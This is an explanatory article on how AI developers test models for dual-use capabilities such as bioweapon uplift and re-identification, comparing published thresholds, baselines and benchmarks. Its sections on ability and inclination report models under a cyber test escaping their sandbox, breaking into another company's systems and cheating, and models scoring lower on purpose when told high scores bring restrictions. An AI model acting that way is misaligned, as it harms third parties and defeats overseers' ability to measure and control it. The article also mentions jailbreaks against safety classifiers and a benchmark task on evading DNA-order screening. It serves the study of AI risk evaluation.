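# Testing AI models for dual-use capabilities before release, and whether a capability can be ruled out

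## Dual-use capabilities and the decision to release a model

A dual-use capability is an ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) model that is useful for legitimate work but could also be used to cause serious harm. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test for such abilities before release, and the results influence who may use a model and under what restrictions. Testing can quickly show that a model has a dangerous ability, since completing the task proves it. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time.

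Biology is the standard example. Anthropic noted in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and that the scientists behind captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A model that helps with such work could also help someone who wants to use the pathogen or the poison to harm people. The usual measure of that help is uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Those other tools, such as internet search without AI, are the baseline. Synthesis uplift is the uplift a model gives someone trying to make a biological or chemical agent.

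Re-identification, a less familiar dual-use capability, means working out who a person is from data or text that doesn't name them. Statistical offices try it on their own data before publication to check that nobody else could do it. Historians use it on unsigned letters, and investigators on networks of fake accounts. A stalker could use the same ability to find someone who has moved away, and a government could use it to identify an anonymous critic.

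Biological weapons and re-identification differ in how much must happen between a model's answer and the harm. According to the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines from a unit of the federal standards agency, public harm often comes at the end of a chain of tasks, and a model helps with only some of them. A weapon requires materials, equipment and practical skill. Re-identification requires none of these, and the harm occurs as soon as the name is revealed. But re-identification usually harms one person at a time, while a biological attack could kill a great many people.

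Official attention has focused on the most severe risks. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined a "dual-use foundation model" with three examples of what one might do: help non-experts with weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists the threats that twelve company policies cover, and re-identification is not among them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out privacy, which the 2025 edition had covered.

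### Ability, inclination and safeguards

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when someone makes a full effort to get the most out of it. This is easy to confuse with what the model is inclined to do and with what its safeguards let users do. Safeguards are measures that limit the use of a capability the model has, such as training it to refuse, filtering requests or admitting only vetted users. If a developer has trained a model to refuse questions about weapons, a tester who counts each refusal as a wrong answer will underestimate what the model knows. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, therefore lists separating refusals from real limits among the conditions for comparing models accurately.

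A model's inclination to misbehave and its ability to cause harm vary independently. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a series from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno observes that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned (departing from what its developers and users intended), for example when it obeys a malicious user. Conversely, a weak model may break rules and do little damage. Inclination and ability can also occur together, as in an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Inclination can also distort measurements of ability. In some experiments that Bengio and colleagues review, models scored lower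 on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

A released product may also do far less than its underlying model can. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. When Anthropic ran its cyberattack tests on Fable 5 in a mode that blocked flagged requests outright, the product made no progress on the tasks. Anthropic described Mythos 5, which uses the same model, as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities in the world.

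A tester who saw only Fable 5 would have reported no offensive ability at all. That report would describe the product accurately but badly understate what the model can do. Even for the product, it would hold only for users who accept a refusal, since nobody in that round of tests tried to get around the classifiers. In separate attempts to defeat them, an external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak (a technique that gets past the safeguards whatever the request) in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a brief test.

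Both verdicts matter, because the one on the product describes what ordinary users get today, while the one on the model describes what becomes available if the safeguards fail, a thief copies the model, or the developer lifts the filters for selected customers. Under Executive Order 14110, a model could meet the definition of a "dual-use foundation model" even if the provider had added technical protections. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests testing the model on its own, with safeguards, and inside the finished application.

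### The choices at release

A developer can take one of five courses, or combine them.

| Course | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do later |
|---|---|---|
| General release | Anyone, through an app or a programming interface, with ordinary safeguards | Add safeguards, close accounts, withdraw the model |
| General release with added safeguards | Anyone, but extra filters block or divert requests in chosen fields | The same, and tighten or loosen the filters |
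| Vetted access only | Approved people or organisations, often with some filters lifted | End or widen access case by case |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model's parameters and runs it on their own machines | Nothing that binds existing copies |
| No release | The developer's own staff | Release later |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 combine the second course with the third. Anthropic also planned to give some biologists Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones, so different customers would use the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, shows the same pairing.

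A developer cannot reverse the release of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. Once the weights are public, as Bengio and colleagues explain, researchers with little money can study the model, adapt it to neglected languages and keep sensitive data on their own computers. Users can also remove the safeguards, and no one can recall the copies. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time after launch and later restored it, which the developer of an open-weight model could not do. Testing before an open-weight release therefore has to cover the model without its safeguards, and even after others have trained it further, because a favourable result with the safeguards in place is of little use.

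One common argument for releasing a model openly is that it adds little danger if similar models are already public. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, follows this reasoning. In its chemical and biological tests, the model performed at or below the level of open models with similar capabilities. This comparison is easy to make and informative, but it repeats any errors in the earlier judgements about those models. Bengio and colleagues add that small increases in risk can accumulate into a large one.

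Keeping a model in-house also carries risk. Someone may steal the weights, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested internally. By METR's count, nine of the twelve company policies include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development.

### Two errors

If testers miss a capability, most of the resulting harm falls on people who never used the model and had no say in its release, such as the victims of an attack or an anonymous writer whose name becomes public. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a market failure, since a company that does not bear the harm has less reason to spend money preventing it. Competition makes this worse, because the company may lose customers to a rival with each extra week of testing.

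The opposite error is to restrict a model for a capability it lacks, which harms legitimate users and the people who would have benefited from their work. The launch of Fable 5 illustrates the effects of restriction, though not this error, because Anthropic's assessments had indicated that the model could give significant uplift to a malicious actor. At first the company blocked almost all biology queries, knowing that this would include harmless ones. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that AI researchers objected immediately, and a company representative conceded in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that some benign requests might be blocked. In August Anthropic retrained the filter, which cut the number of biology-related queries diverted to a weaker model by about 85 per cent in its own tests. Most of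 the people who benefited were asking about lab results, symptoms or coursework. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design were still diverted, which left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

The filter blocked those requests because it misjudged individual questions. Misjudging the model's capabilities has larger consequences, because that judgment determines whether a filter is needed at all. If Fable 5 had been harmless in biology, every diverted question would have been a loss with no safety benefit. The same would be true if a model refused to help archivists and journalists identify people because it was wrongly judged able to do so.

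Acting before the evidence is clear can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for better evidence can leave the public exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. In 2025 several developers chose caution and released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. This reverses the burden of proof, which is easy to defend when the potential harm is catastrophic. But if no test could ever rule out such help for a sufficiently capable model, the extra safeguards would apply whatever the testers found, and the testing would not influence that decision.

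### From threat model to outside check

To reach a verdict, evaluators start with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, with what resources, by which stages, and where a model could help. A novice with basic laboratory training is a different case from a state weapons programme, as is a lone harasser with a search engine from a security service with its own databases. Musheno compares each actor to someone on a ladder with some rungs already in place, where the danger of a model depends on which missing rungs it supplies.

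Capability evaluations then test the model on tasks drawn from the threat model. How much these tests reveal depends on elicitation, the effort put into getting the model to show its full ability through tools, prompts, time and further training. Even a high score doesn't show whether people can use the model's help, so some developers run human trials in which one group works with the model and another with the baseline tools. Because it would be illegal and unethical to have volunteers make a weapon, researchers use proxy tasks, which are harmless or partial versions of the dangerous one.

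The developer compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability that, under its own policy or a law, calls for stronger safeguards or stops release. The developer then decides whether to release the model, and outsiders such as government institutes or independent evaluators may check the evidence. In practice, the process is less orderly. The Frontier Model Forum notes that different evaluations may run in parallel or repeatedly, and that for a model well behind the frontier, a simple comparison with an earlier, safe model is usually enough.

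Companies wrote the first rules of this kind. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, the same year METR introduced the concept. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to do the same. According to METR, twelve had published policies by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds. Governments then began to turn the practice into obligations. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, agree to set measurable tiers of risk. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

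### Open-ended and bounded claims

Whether testing can establish what a model can or cannot do depends largely on how the claim is worded. "This model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon" is open-ended because it specifies an outcome but no actor, tools, budget, baseline or success rate. Testers could refute it with one success, but they could not establish it through any number of failures, because somebody with more money or better tools might succeed where they did not.

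A bounded claim specifies the task, the resources, the success rate and the baseline for comparison, so that a test can contradict it. In an invented example, a developer claims that biology graduates with eight weeks, an ordinary teaching laboratory and a fixed budget complete a set of harmless proxy tasks at most five percentage points more often with the unfiltered model than with internet search alone. For re-identification, the claim that "the model cannot unmask anonymous writers" is open-ended. A bounded version would be that the model, with web search and one dollar of computing per case, correctly names fewer than one in a hundred of a group of consenting volunteers, and no more than a human investigator does with a search engine and an hour per case.

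The claim about biology graduates is precise, but it gives no assurance about experts, states, or tools that appear a year after release. People nearly always worry about something more open-ended, such as whether the model can help someone build a weapon or track them down. It is uncertain whether testing can ever rule out a capability described so generally, or only a narrower claim that specifies actors, tools and success rates.

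## Turning a named danger into a claim that can be tested

The claim that a model "could help make a weapon" is too open-ended to test. To make it testable, evaluators have to specify who is using the model, what that person can already do, how much money and time they have, which stages of the work they need help with, what they would use without the model, how often they would have to succeed, and how much harm would follow.

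### Building the claim

The choice of actor comes first because most of the other decisions depend on it. In a risk report of February 2026, Anthropic distinguished two dangers. Individuals or small groups with limited resources might use a model to obtain known chemical or biological weapons. Better-funded programmes, including secret ones that may already exist in breach of international agreements, might use it to develop new ones. The small group lacks knowledge that any specialist has, while the programme already employs specialists, so a model helps the programme only by saving those specialists time or contributing something they can't.

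Participants' starting skill is hard to specify precisely. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. A software engineer and a microbiologist would both qualify, but only the microbiologist is likely to have worked in a laboratory, so a trial that recruited software engineers might produce a different result from one that recruited microbiologists.

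The design of a test depends partly on how long the project is expected to take. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need months and dozens of queries, so it worries most about sustained help and jailbreaks that keep working throughout a project. If that is right, a test made up of single questions measures the wrong thing. But the company acknowledges that it is unsure whether someone could get a detailed plan in one session and then continue without AI.

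A model's help matters most at the stage where the actor would otherwise fail. Suppose a group gets one attempt at each of four independent stages, with a 90 per cent chance of passing each of three and a 10 per cent chance of passing the other. Its overall chance of success is about 7 per cent. A model that makes the three easy stages certain raises this to only 10 per cent, while one that raises the chance of passing the hard stage to 50 per cent raises it to about 36 per cent. A score averaged over all four stages would not show this difference.

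The size of the harm determines which weapons are in scope. Anthropic gives priority to biological agents that could cause a pandemic. It argues that chemical attacks would probably have to be repeated many times to do comparable damage, which would give the authorities a chance to notice. It set aside radiological and nuclear weapons for now because access to materials limits those projects more than knowledge does.

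The claim still needs a baseline and a success rate. If a model raises a group's chance of success from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, it has tripled the chance, yet the group would still fail 97 times in 100. Whether this counts as serious help depends on how many groups would try and how many people a single success could kill.

An evaluator who has made these decisions can rewrite the original worry as a more precise claim. "The model could help make a weapon" becomes "the model could help a science graduate produce a known agent", then "could help such a graduate do so within a year on a modest budget", and finally "could raise that graduate's chance of success from one in twenty with a search engine to at least one in five". Evaluators can test even the final version only through proxy tasks, and Anthropic gives this as one reason it is uncertain what strong test results mean in practice.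 It also doesn't know how skilled real attackers would be, and experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain by doing the work, matters.

### Anthropic's threshold for known weapons

Published capability thresholds include only some of these decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (effective 8 July 2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for novel ones (CB-2). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that at both thresholds the company commits to keeping at least its existing stronger protections, whatever its competitors do.

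A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them, where the weapons have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Testers can confirm participants' technical backgrounds by checking their degrees. They can assess creation and deployment only indirectly, through proxy tasks, and a written plan doesn't show that someone can build a working weapon. Specialists in weapons and disease have to judge whether a weapon has catastrophic potential, because testing the model can't establish that.

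"Significantly help" is the most important phrase, but it has no stated amount or baseline. The 2026 sentence also refers to "individuals or groups" without saying how large a group may be, how much it may spend or how long it has. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 was more explicit. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary that reproduces that policy, the company compared what attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumed that they had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. An evaluator could have designed a trial from that description, but to test the 2026 sentence, the evaluator has to supply the missing terms.

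Anthropic does supply numbers, though in its tests and not in the threshold. Its February risk report lists a line of 2.8 times the control group's score for one human trial, and a line of 0.8 for a set of long virology tasks. A test can show whether a model has passed either line, but not whether 2.8 times the score on a two-day planning exercise amounts to significant help with a real weapon. Whoever chose the number made that judgement, and a different choice would have been hard to call wrong.

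### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic defines CB-2 in much more detail. It covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. Anthropic explains that a well-resourced team could use such a model to carry out the whole project, from designing an agent to deploying it, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

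Anthropic clarifies several of these terms in footnotes. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from leading international programmes, and Anthropic says it has in mind a team that a real attacker could plausibly assemble. The small number of specialists means, for example, hundreds. "Otherwise" refers to a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. The harm is comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse.

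In principle, a tester could arrange or check the budget, the qualifications and the comparison models. The harm has a named yardstick, which is an improvement on "catastrophic", but nobody can measure the death toll of a weapon that doesn't exist, so experts have to estimate it.

"Functionally substitute" is harder to judge. Testers can compare a model with specialists on separate tasks, but a leading scientist also has a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing and when to abandon one, and there is no agreed scale for measuring that. Anthropic's verdicts have depended on these qualities. According to its system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, when Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed CB-2, it cited limitations in open-ended reasoning, strategic judgement and sorting good hypotheses from bad ones.

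The threshold is also based on the assumption that scarce expertise is the primary barrier for weapons programmes. If a programme could manage with less eminent scientists but gets stuck on something else, a model might remove that obstacle without replacing any world-leading specialist. The model would then be dangerous in the way Anthropic fears but still fall short of CB-2. No evaluation of the model would reveal this error, because the error is in the threat model.

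Anthropic admitted in February that this danger was "inherently difficult to connect to AI capability evaluations" and that it had not yet worked out which kinds of help would matter most. In its July policy, Anthropic says that for all its thresholds, it can't yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed them.

### What changed in 2026

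The wording of CB-2 dates from version 3.3 of the policy, which took effect on 26 May 2026, and version 3.4 did not change it. From February until then, the threshold covered models able to "significantly help threat actors", for example moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to create or obtain and deploy weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The version before that, which METR quotes in its collection of company policies, concerned moderately resourced state programmes and gave substantial acceleration of existing processes as one example of the uplift that would count.

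Anthropic (2026) says on its policy updates page that it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The Opus 4.8 system card presents the change as a clarification of what the company had always meant, and adds that Anthropic's earlier arguments for why a model had not crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one.

The revision was more than a clarification, because it changed which models the threshold covers. It lowered the bar for harm from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it, and raised the bar for the model's contribution from significant help to replacing a rare expert. A model that let an already competent team finish in half the time, without replacing anyone, might have crossed the February threshold but would not cross the May one. A model that could stand in for a leading specialist, but only on a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19,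 would cross only the May threshold.

A model could plausibly speed up teams that are already capable. In the same system card, Anthropic judges that Opus 4.8 gives limited uplift to people who couldn't already develop such weapons, but is uncertain how much it might speed up those who have the expertise. That uncertainty would have been directly relevant to the verdict under the February wording, but it matters much less under the May wording because speeding up experts is different from replacing them.

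There is still a reasonable case for the change, because "significantly help" is so vague that a good search engine might qualify. A threshold that every useful scientific model crosses gives no guidance about any of them. The new wording at least describes a situation that people can argue about with evidence. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, the blogger thezvi notes that the company's threshold definitions have become more specific and detailed. More detail makes a threshold easier to test, but a dangerous model can also more easily fall just outside it.

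### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version that METR reproduced in December 2025, has a "High" threshold similar in subject to CB-1. A model reaches it if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The framework defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and it compares the model's assistance with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

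"Counterfactual" is the most useful word here, since it commits OpenAI to a comparison, and the date sets the baseline. Testers can check participants' training, and "known" narrows the field to agents that specialists can list. "Enables" is stricter than Anthropic's "help" because, read literally, it requires that novices succeed where they would otherwise have failed, although OpenAI doesn't say how many of them or how often. "Meaningful" needs judgement, as "significantly" does. OpenAI also has a "Critical" threshold, which a model can reach either by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat or by completing the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention, once someone has connected it to the necessary equipment. The condition about human intervention is unusually clear, since an observer could see whether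 people had to step in.

Google DeepMind's threshold, in the same collection, is based on expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by its size. It covers models that give actors with low to medium resources uplift in "reference scenarios", resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. In principle, this makes it possible to compare a small rise in the chance of a pandemic with a large rise in the chance of a minor poisoning, which the other wordings do not allow. In practice, testing shows only how people perform in the chosen scenarios. How many people would try, how often they would succeed and how many would die have to be estimated, and "severe" is again a matter of judgement.

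Microsoft's definition of its lowest risk level can confuse a model's ability with its inclination. A model qualifies as low risk if it "does not respond" to queries about developing and delivering attacks, or if it gives only information that is already public. Read literally, that would include a highly knowledgeable model that Microsoft had trained to refuse. The company argues that qualitative thresholds in general offer flexibility while the understanding of these risks is still developing. METR observes that xAI and Magic rely more heavily on numerical benchmarks. Anyone can check whether a model's score passes a numerical threshold, but the developer still has to show that the score is related to the danger.

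### The 2023 federal definition

Executive Order 14110, since revoked, addressed the same danger through a legal definition. A "dual-use foundation model" had to meet technical conditions such as broad training data, usefulness in a wide range of contexts and at least tens of billions of parameters. It also had to show high performance, or be one that "could be easily modified" to show it, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's first example of such a task was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

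The parameter count needs no test if the developer reports it honestly. It is also the condition least related to danger, since a small model trained on biological data might be more useful to a weapon-maker than a large one trained on novels. The term "non-experts" helps testers decide whom to recruit as participants. "Substantially lowering the barrier" has the same problem as "significantly help", and the order named no baseline to measure the barrier against.

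The clause about modification went further than the company thresholds quoted above. A model that failed every capability test on the day of release could still fall under the definition if someone could bring out the ability with a little more training. This made sense for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. But the order didn't define "easily", and the answer would depend on whether someone had a thousand dollars, a week and one competent engineer, or a million dollars and a research team. A tester can show that the clause applies by retraining the model cheaply and bringing out the ability, but a failed attempt doesn't show that other attempts would also fail.

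The drafters seem to have expected such difficulties. Until the government worked out better technical conditions, the duty to report applied to models trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Officials could apply this rule without evaluating any models, but they would not know whether the models it covered were dangerous.

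The table sets the five wordings side by side.

| | CB-1 | CB-2 | OpenAI, High | Google DeepMind | 2023 order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | People with basic technical backgrounds | Team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Novices with basic relevant training | Actors with low to medium resources | Non-experts |
| Model's contribution | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for rare experts | "Meaningful" assistance that enables | Uplift that adds expected harm | "Substantially lowering the barrier" |
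| Harm | Potentially catastrophic | COVID-19 or worse | Known threats, no size given | "Severe scale" | "Serious risk" |
| Baseline | None stated | Best AI models of 2023 | Tools of 2021 | No generative AI | None stated |
| Success rate | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| What testers can fix or check | Education | Education, budget, comparison models | Education, comparison tools | Resources, comparison tools | Expertise, parameter count |

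The empty row for success rates is the most serious gap. Without a rate, a model counts as enabling novices whether one novice succeeds after a hundred attempts or fifty novices out of a hundred succeed. Evaluators have to choose a rate when they design a trial, and they may then defend it as an interpretation of a sentence that does not contain one.

### How the baseline changes the verdict

A model's uplift depends on the comparison as much as on the model. In the trial for which Anthropic set its line at 2.8, participants drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders scored it. According to Anthropic, people with internet access but no Claude model scored 25 per cent on average, people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 per cent, and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. The Opus 4 group's score was 2.53 times the internet group's, which is under the line, and about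 1.5 times the Sonnet 4 group's.

Suppose the comparison group had used Sonnet 4, on the argument that it was already on the market. The baseline would have been 42 per cent, and Opus 4's 63 per cent would have been only 1.5 times that. No model could have crossed the line, since 2.8 times 42 per cent is more than 100 per cent. But if the internet group, who never used the model, had scored 22 per cent instead of 25, Opus 4 would have reached 2.86 times the baseline and crossed the line.

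The published baselines differ by more than that. OpenAI's baseline of 2021 predates ChatGPT, so even help from a 2022 chatbot counts as uplift. Anthropic's baseline for CB-2 is 2023, which includes GPT-4 and its contemporaries. All else being equal, a model will cross a threshold sooner with OpenAI's baseline. METR quotes Meta as asking to what extent a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which suggests a baseline that includes everything else available, including rival models. Under a rule like that, a dangerous model that would otherwise fail the test might pass if another company had already released an identical one.

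Fixing the baseline at a past date stops a series of companies from each citing the last release as proof that theirs adds nothing. It also lets evaluators compare this year's verdict with one from two years ago. But the baseline becomes less realistic over time. Researchers can tell volunteers not to use chatbots, but they can't easily give them the internet of 2021, because search engines now answer questions with AI and much of what they find was written with its help. And once every new model far exceeds the tools of 2021, comparing a model with those tools is little help in judging whether withholding it would protect anyone.

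A developer can report both kinds of baseline. A fixed one shows how much AI as a whole has added to what attackers can do, and a current one shows how much this release adds. Anthropic's policy makes a similar distinction between absolute risk and marginal risk, which is the risk its own models add given the models other companies have. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company. This is a sensible precaution, because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument the most convenient.

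### Deciding the response in advance

A well-defined claim is of limited use if nobody has decided what to do when a test confirms it. The draft guidelines of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advise developers to identify possible misuses and the people who might attempt them, and to plan how they will manage the risk, before they have a finished model that they are eager to sell. The weakness of the guidance is that it is voluntary and sets no threshold of its own, so two companies could both follow it faithfully and choose very different thresholds. It also depends on foresight, because developers won't prepare a test for a misuse they haven't thought of.

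An if-then scheme also specifies what the government or the developer will do if a tool has a given capability. In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Lee et al. (2026), a team at the research institute RAND, propose such a scheme for AI tools made for biology, as opposed to general chatbots. They argue that no mechanism now exists for tying safeguards to specific advances in these tools, and that current governance can't respond to a new hazardous capability in anything close to real time. Their scheme links particular capabilities to risk thresholds and policy responses, and includes steps that policymakers can take beforehand. Such a scheme is appealing because officials who have already agreed on a response don't have to start debating it after the danger appears.

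Anthropic's history suggests that both halves of an if-then rule, the test and the safeguards it triggers, can go out of date. The company's first policy, in 2023, relied on evaluations specified in advance. It dropped them in October 2024 because, according to the policy's changelog, predefined tests could miss emerging risks or prove too conservative, and its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It later gave up fixed lists of safeguards for future models too, calling them overly rigid. But a company that decides what counts as crossing a threshold after seeing the results can find a reason why its model hasn't crossed it. Publishing the tests beforehand, and giving reasons for any later change, would let the company update them while making it harder to explain away a result.

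A further proposal is to keep thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and put warning levels between them. The argument is that evaluators can't ethically obtain the evidence needed to show that a model has crossed CB-2, which is something close to proof that it can support an entire weapons project. But they can conclude that it hasn't crossed CB-2 by pointing to one part of the project where it seems weak, so even a careful and honest developer will tend towards that conclusion. Warning levels would be based on partial evidence that trials can produce, such as how much time experts save or how often they have to correct the model. The developer would commit to a response at each level before seeing the results.

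Scales with more than two levels already exist. Microsoft has four levels, and OpenAI formerly had a "medium" level, which o1-preview and o1-mini reached because they could help experts with operational planning for known biological threats. In its current policy, Anthropic says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible for automated AI research, but it does not suggest them for biology.

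The main objection is that partial evidence of danger is usually also evidence of usefulness. A model that saves a vaccine researcher weeks of work will reach a warning level based on time saved, and if each warning brings new restrictions, most of the people affected will be doing legitimate science. Anthropic made a related point about novel weapons in February, when it doubted that restricting every relevant use would pass a cost-benefit test, given the harm to life-science research. The objection is strongest if warning levels trigger filters, and much weaker if they trigger closer study, such as a new human trial or an outside review, which costs the developer money but doesn't restrict the vaccine researcher.

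## Question sets and simulated tasks: what the scores show

Most capability evaluations need no human participants. Evaluators give the model questions or tasks, mark the results, often automatically, and repeat the test on each new version. These tests are proxies that omit parts of the real work. Written questions about biology omit the most, followed by questions about failed experiments and then computer-based design tasks. Simulated laboratory work omits the least of any automated test.

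### Knowledge questions

The simplest test is a list of questions with an answer key. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. It was built mainly to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous information. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, compares many of its questions to a science quiz. A model that does badly on WMDP lacks textbook knowledge that a weapon-maker would probably need, but one that does well may know no more than a diligent student could learn from a good library.

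Multiple-choice questions also make it hard to tell knowledge from recognition. Someone who can't recall the capital of Laos may still pick it out from a list of four cities, as Batalis (2026) points out in *What Did We Actually Measure?* SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, avoids this problem in its World-Class Biology test by having the model write its own answers, which are marked against a list of points that must or must not appear. The 96 questions cover knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. In April 2026 SecureBio reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 53.2 per cent. The model did better than every human expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

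### Laboratory troubleshooting

In a troubleshooting test, the model has to work out why an experiment failed or what to change. This comes closer to measuring the danger, because someone following written instructions is most likely to need help when the instructions don't work. One early example is ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench, a set of tests that the research organisation FutureHouse built to measure how useful models are to biologists. FutureHouse put errors into published protocols and asked models to find them. Ho and Berg doubt that planted errors resemble real ones and note that an attacker could just read the correct protocol.

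SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is more demanding. Its 322 questions, some with images, cover practical problems in virology laboratories. They concern methods with both good and harmful uses, but SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material. According to Ho and Berg, SecureBio wanted questions that nobody could answer by searching the internet, and many of them depend on tacit knowledge.

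Virologists with internet access answered questions in their own specialities and scored 22.1 per cent on average, a baseline that SecureBio now puts at 21.6 per cent. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), reports that the best model in the original study scored 43.8 per cent. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 per cent, more than any expert who had taken the test. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's newest flagship model scored about 61 per cent, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra.

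These percentages make the gap in knowledge look larger than it is, because an answer counts only if it includes every correct option and no wrong one. If each question had five statements to judge, an expert who was right about 75 per cent of the statements would get about 24 per cent of the questions right, while a model that was right about 90 per cent would get about 59 per cent. The model would still know more, but by less than these scores suggest. Strict marking does make guessing much less effective. Random answers would be right about 3 per cent of the time in this example, compared with 25 per cent on an ordinary question with four options.

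A high VCT score shows that a model can often diagnose a problem that a virologist has described clearly. The test doesn't measure how well a model can help a novice, who might not notice the problem or might leave out the detail that explains it.

### Design work on a computer

In design tests, the model works as an agent, using software tools over many steps and submitting a finished product. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight leading models three such tasks: designing pieces of DNA that a laboratory could order and assemble, designing DNA orders that would get past suppliers' safety screening, and programming a liquid-handling robot. Each model attempted each task ten times. A program checked the results against criteria fixed in advance, so the scores did not depend on a marker's opinion.

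Liu and colleagues recruited biologists who could program and had doctorates or equivalent experience. They had up to five hours for each task, earned $200 for completing it and were not allowed to use AI. On average they scored 33 per cent on DNA design, 22 per cent on evading screening and 20 per cent on programming the robot. Several models did far better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had perfect scores on the robot task, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on DNA design. The models did worst on evading screening, which required more original reasoning.

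The human baseline is limited because only nine to thirteen people attempted each task, and some of their errors were in programming rather than biology. A biologist working with a programmer might have done better, and a real group could include both.

Refusals also complicate the results. Liu and colleagues conclude that all the models outperformed the median expert on all three tasks, but three of the eight refused every attempt at evading screening, so they had no scores to compare on that task. Evaluators often leave refused questions out of the score, which makes sense when they want to measure ability, but the remaining questions may be easier. Claude Opus 4 had the highest score on the molecular biology test in SecureBio's April comparison, after refusing more than half of the questions. Its successor got a perfect score on DNA design, also after refusing more than half of its attempts.

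To see whether the robot results held outside a simulation, Liu and colleagues had o4-mini-high, an older OpenAI model, write programs for a real robot that assembled DNA from a standard commercial kit. A human assistant told the model where everything was and passed on error messages until the program ran. All three experiments produced the correct DNA, a higher success rate than in the simulation. Liu and colleagues suggest the model did worse in the simulation because it hadn't always checked its work there. A simulated test can therefore understate what a model can do with ordinary human help.

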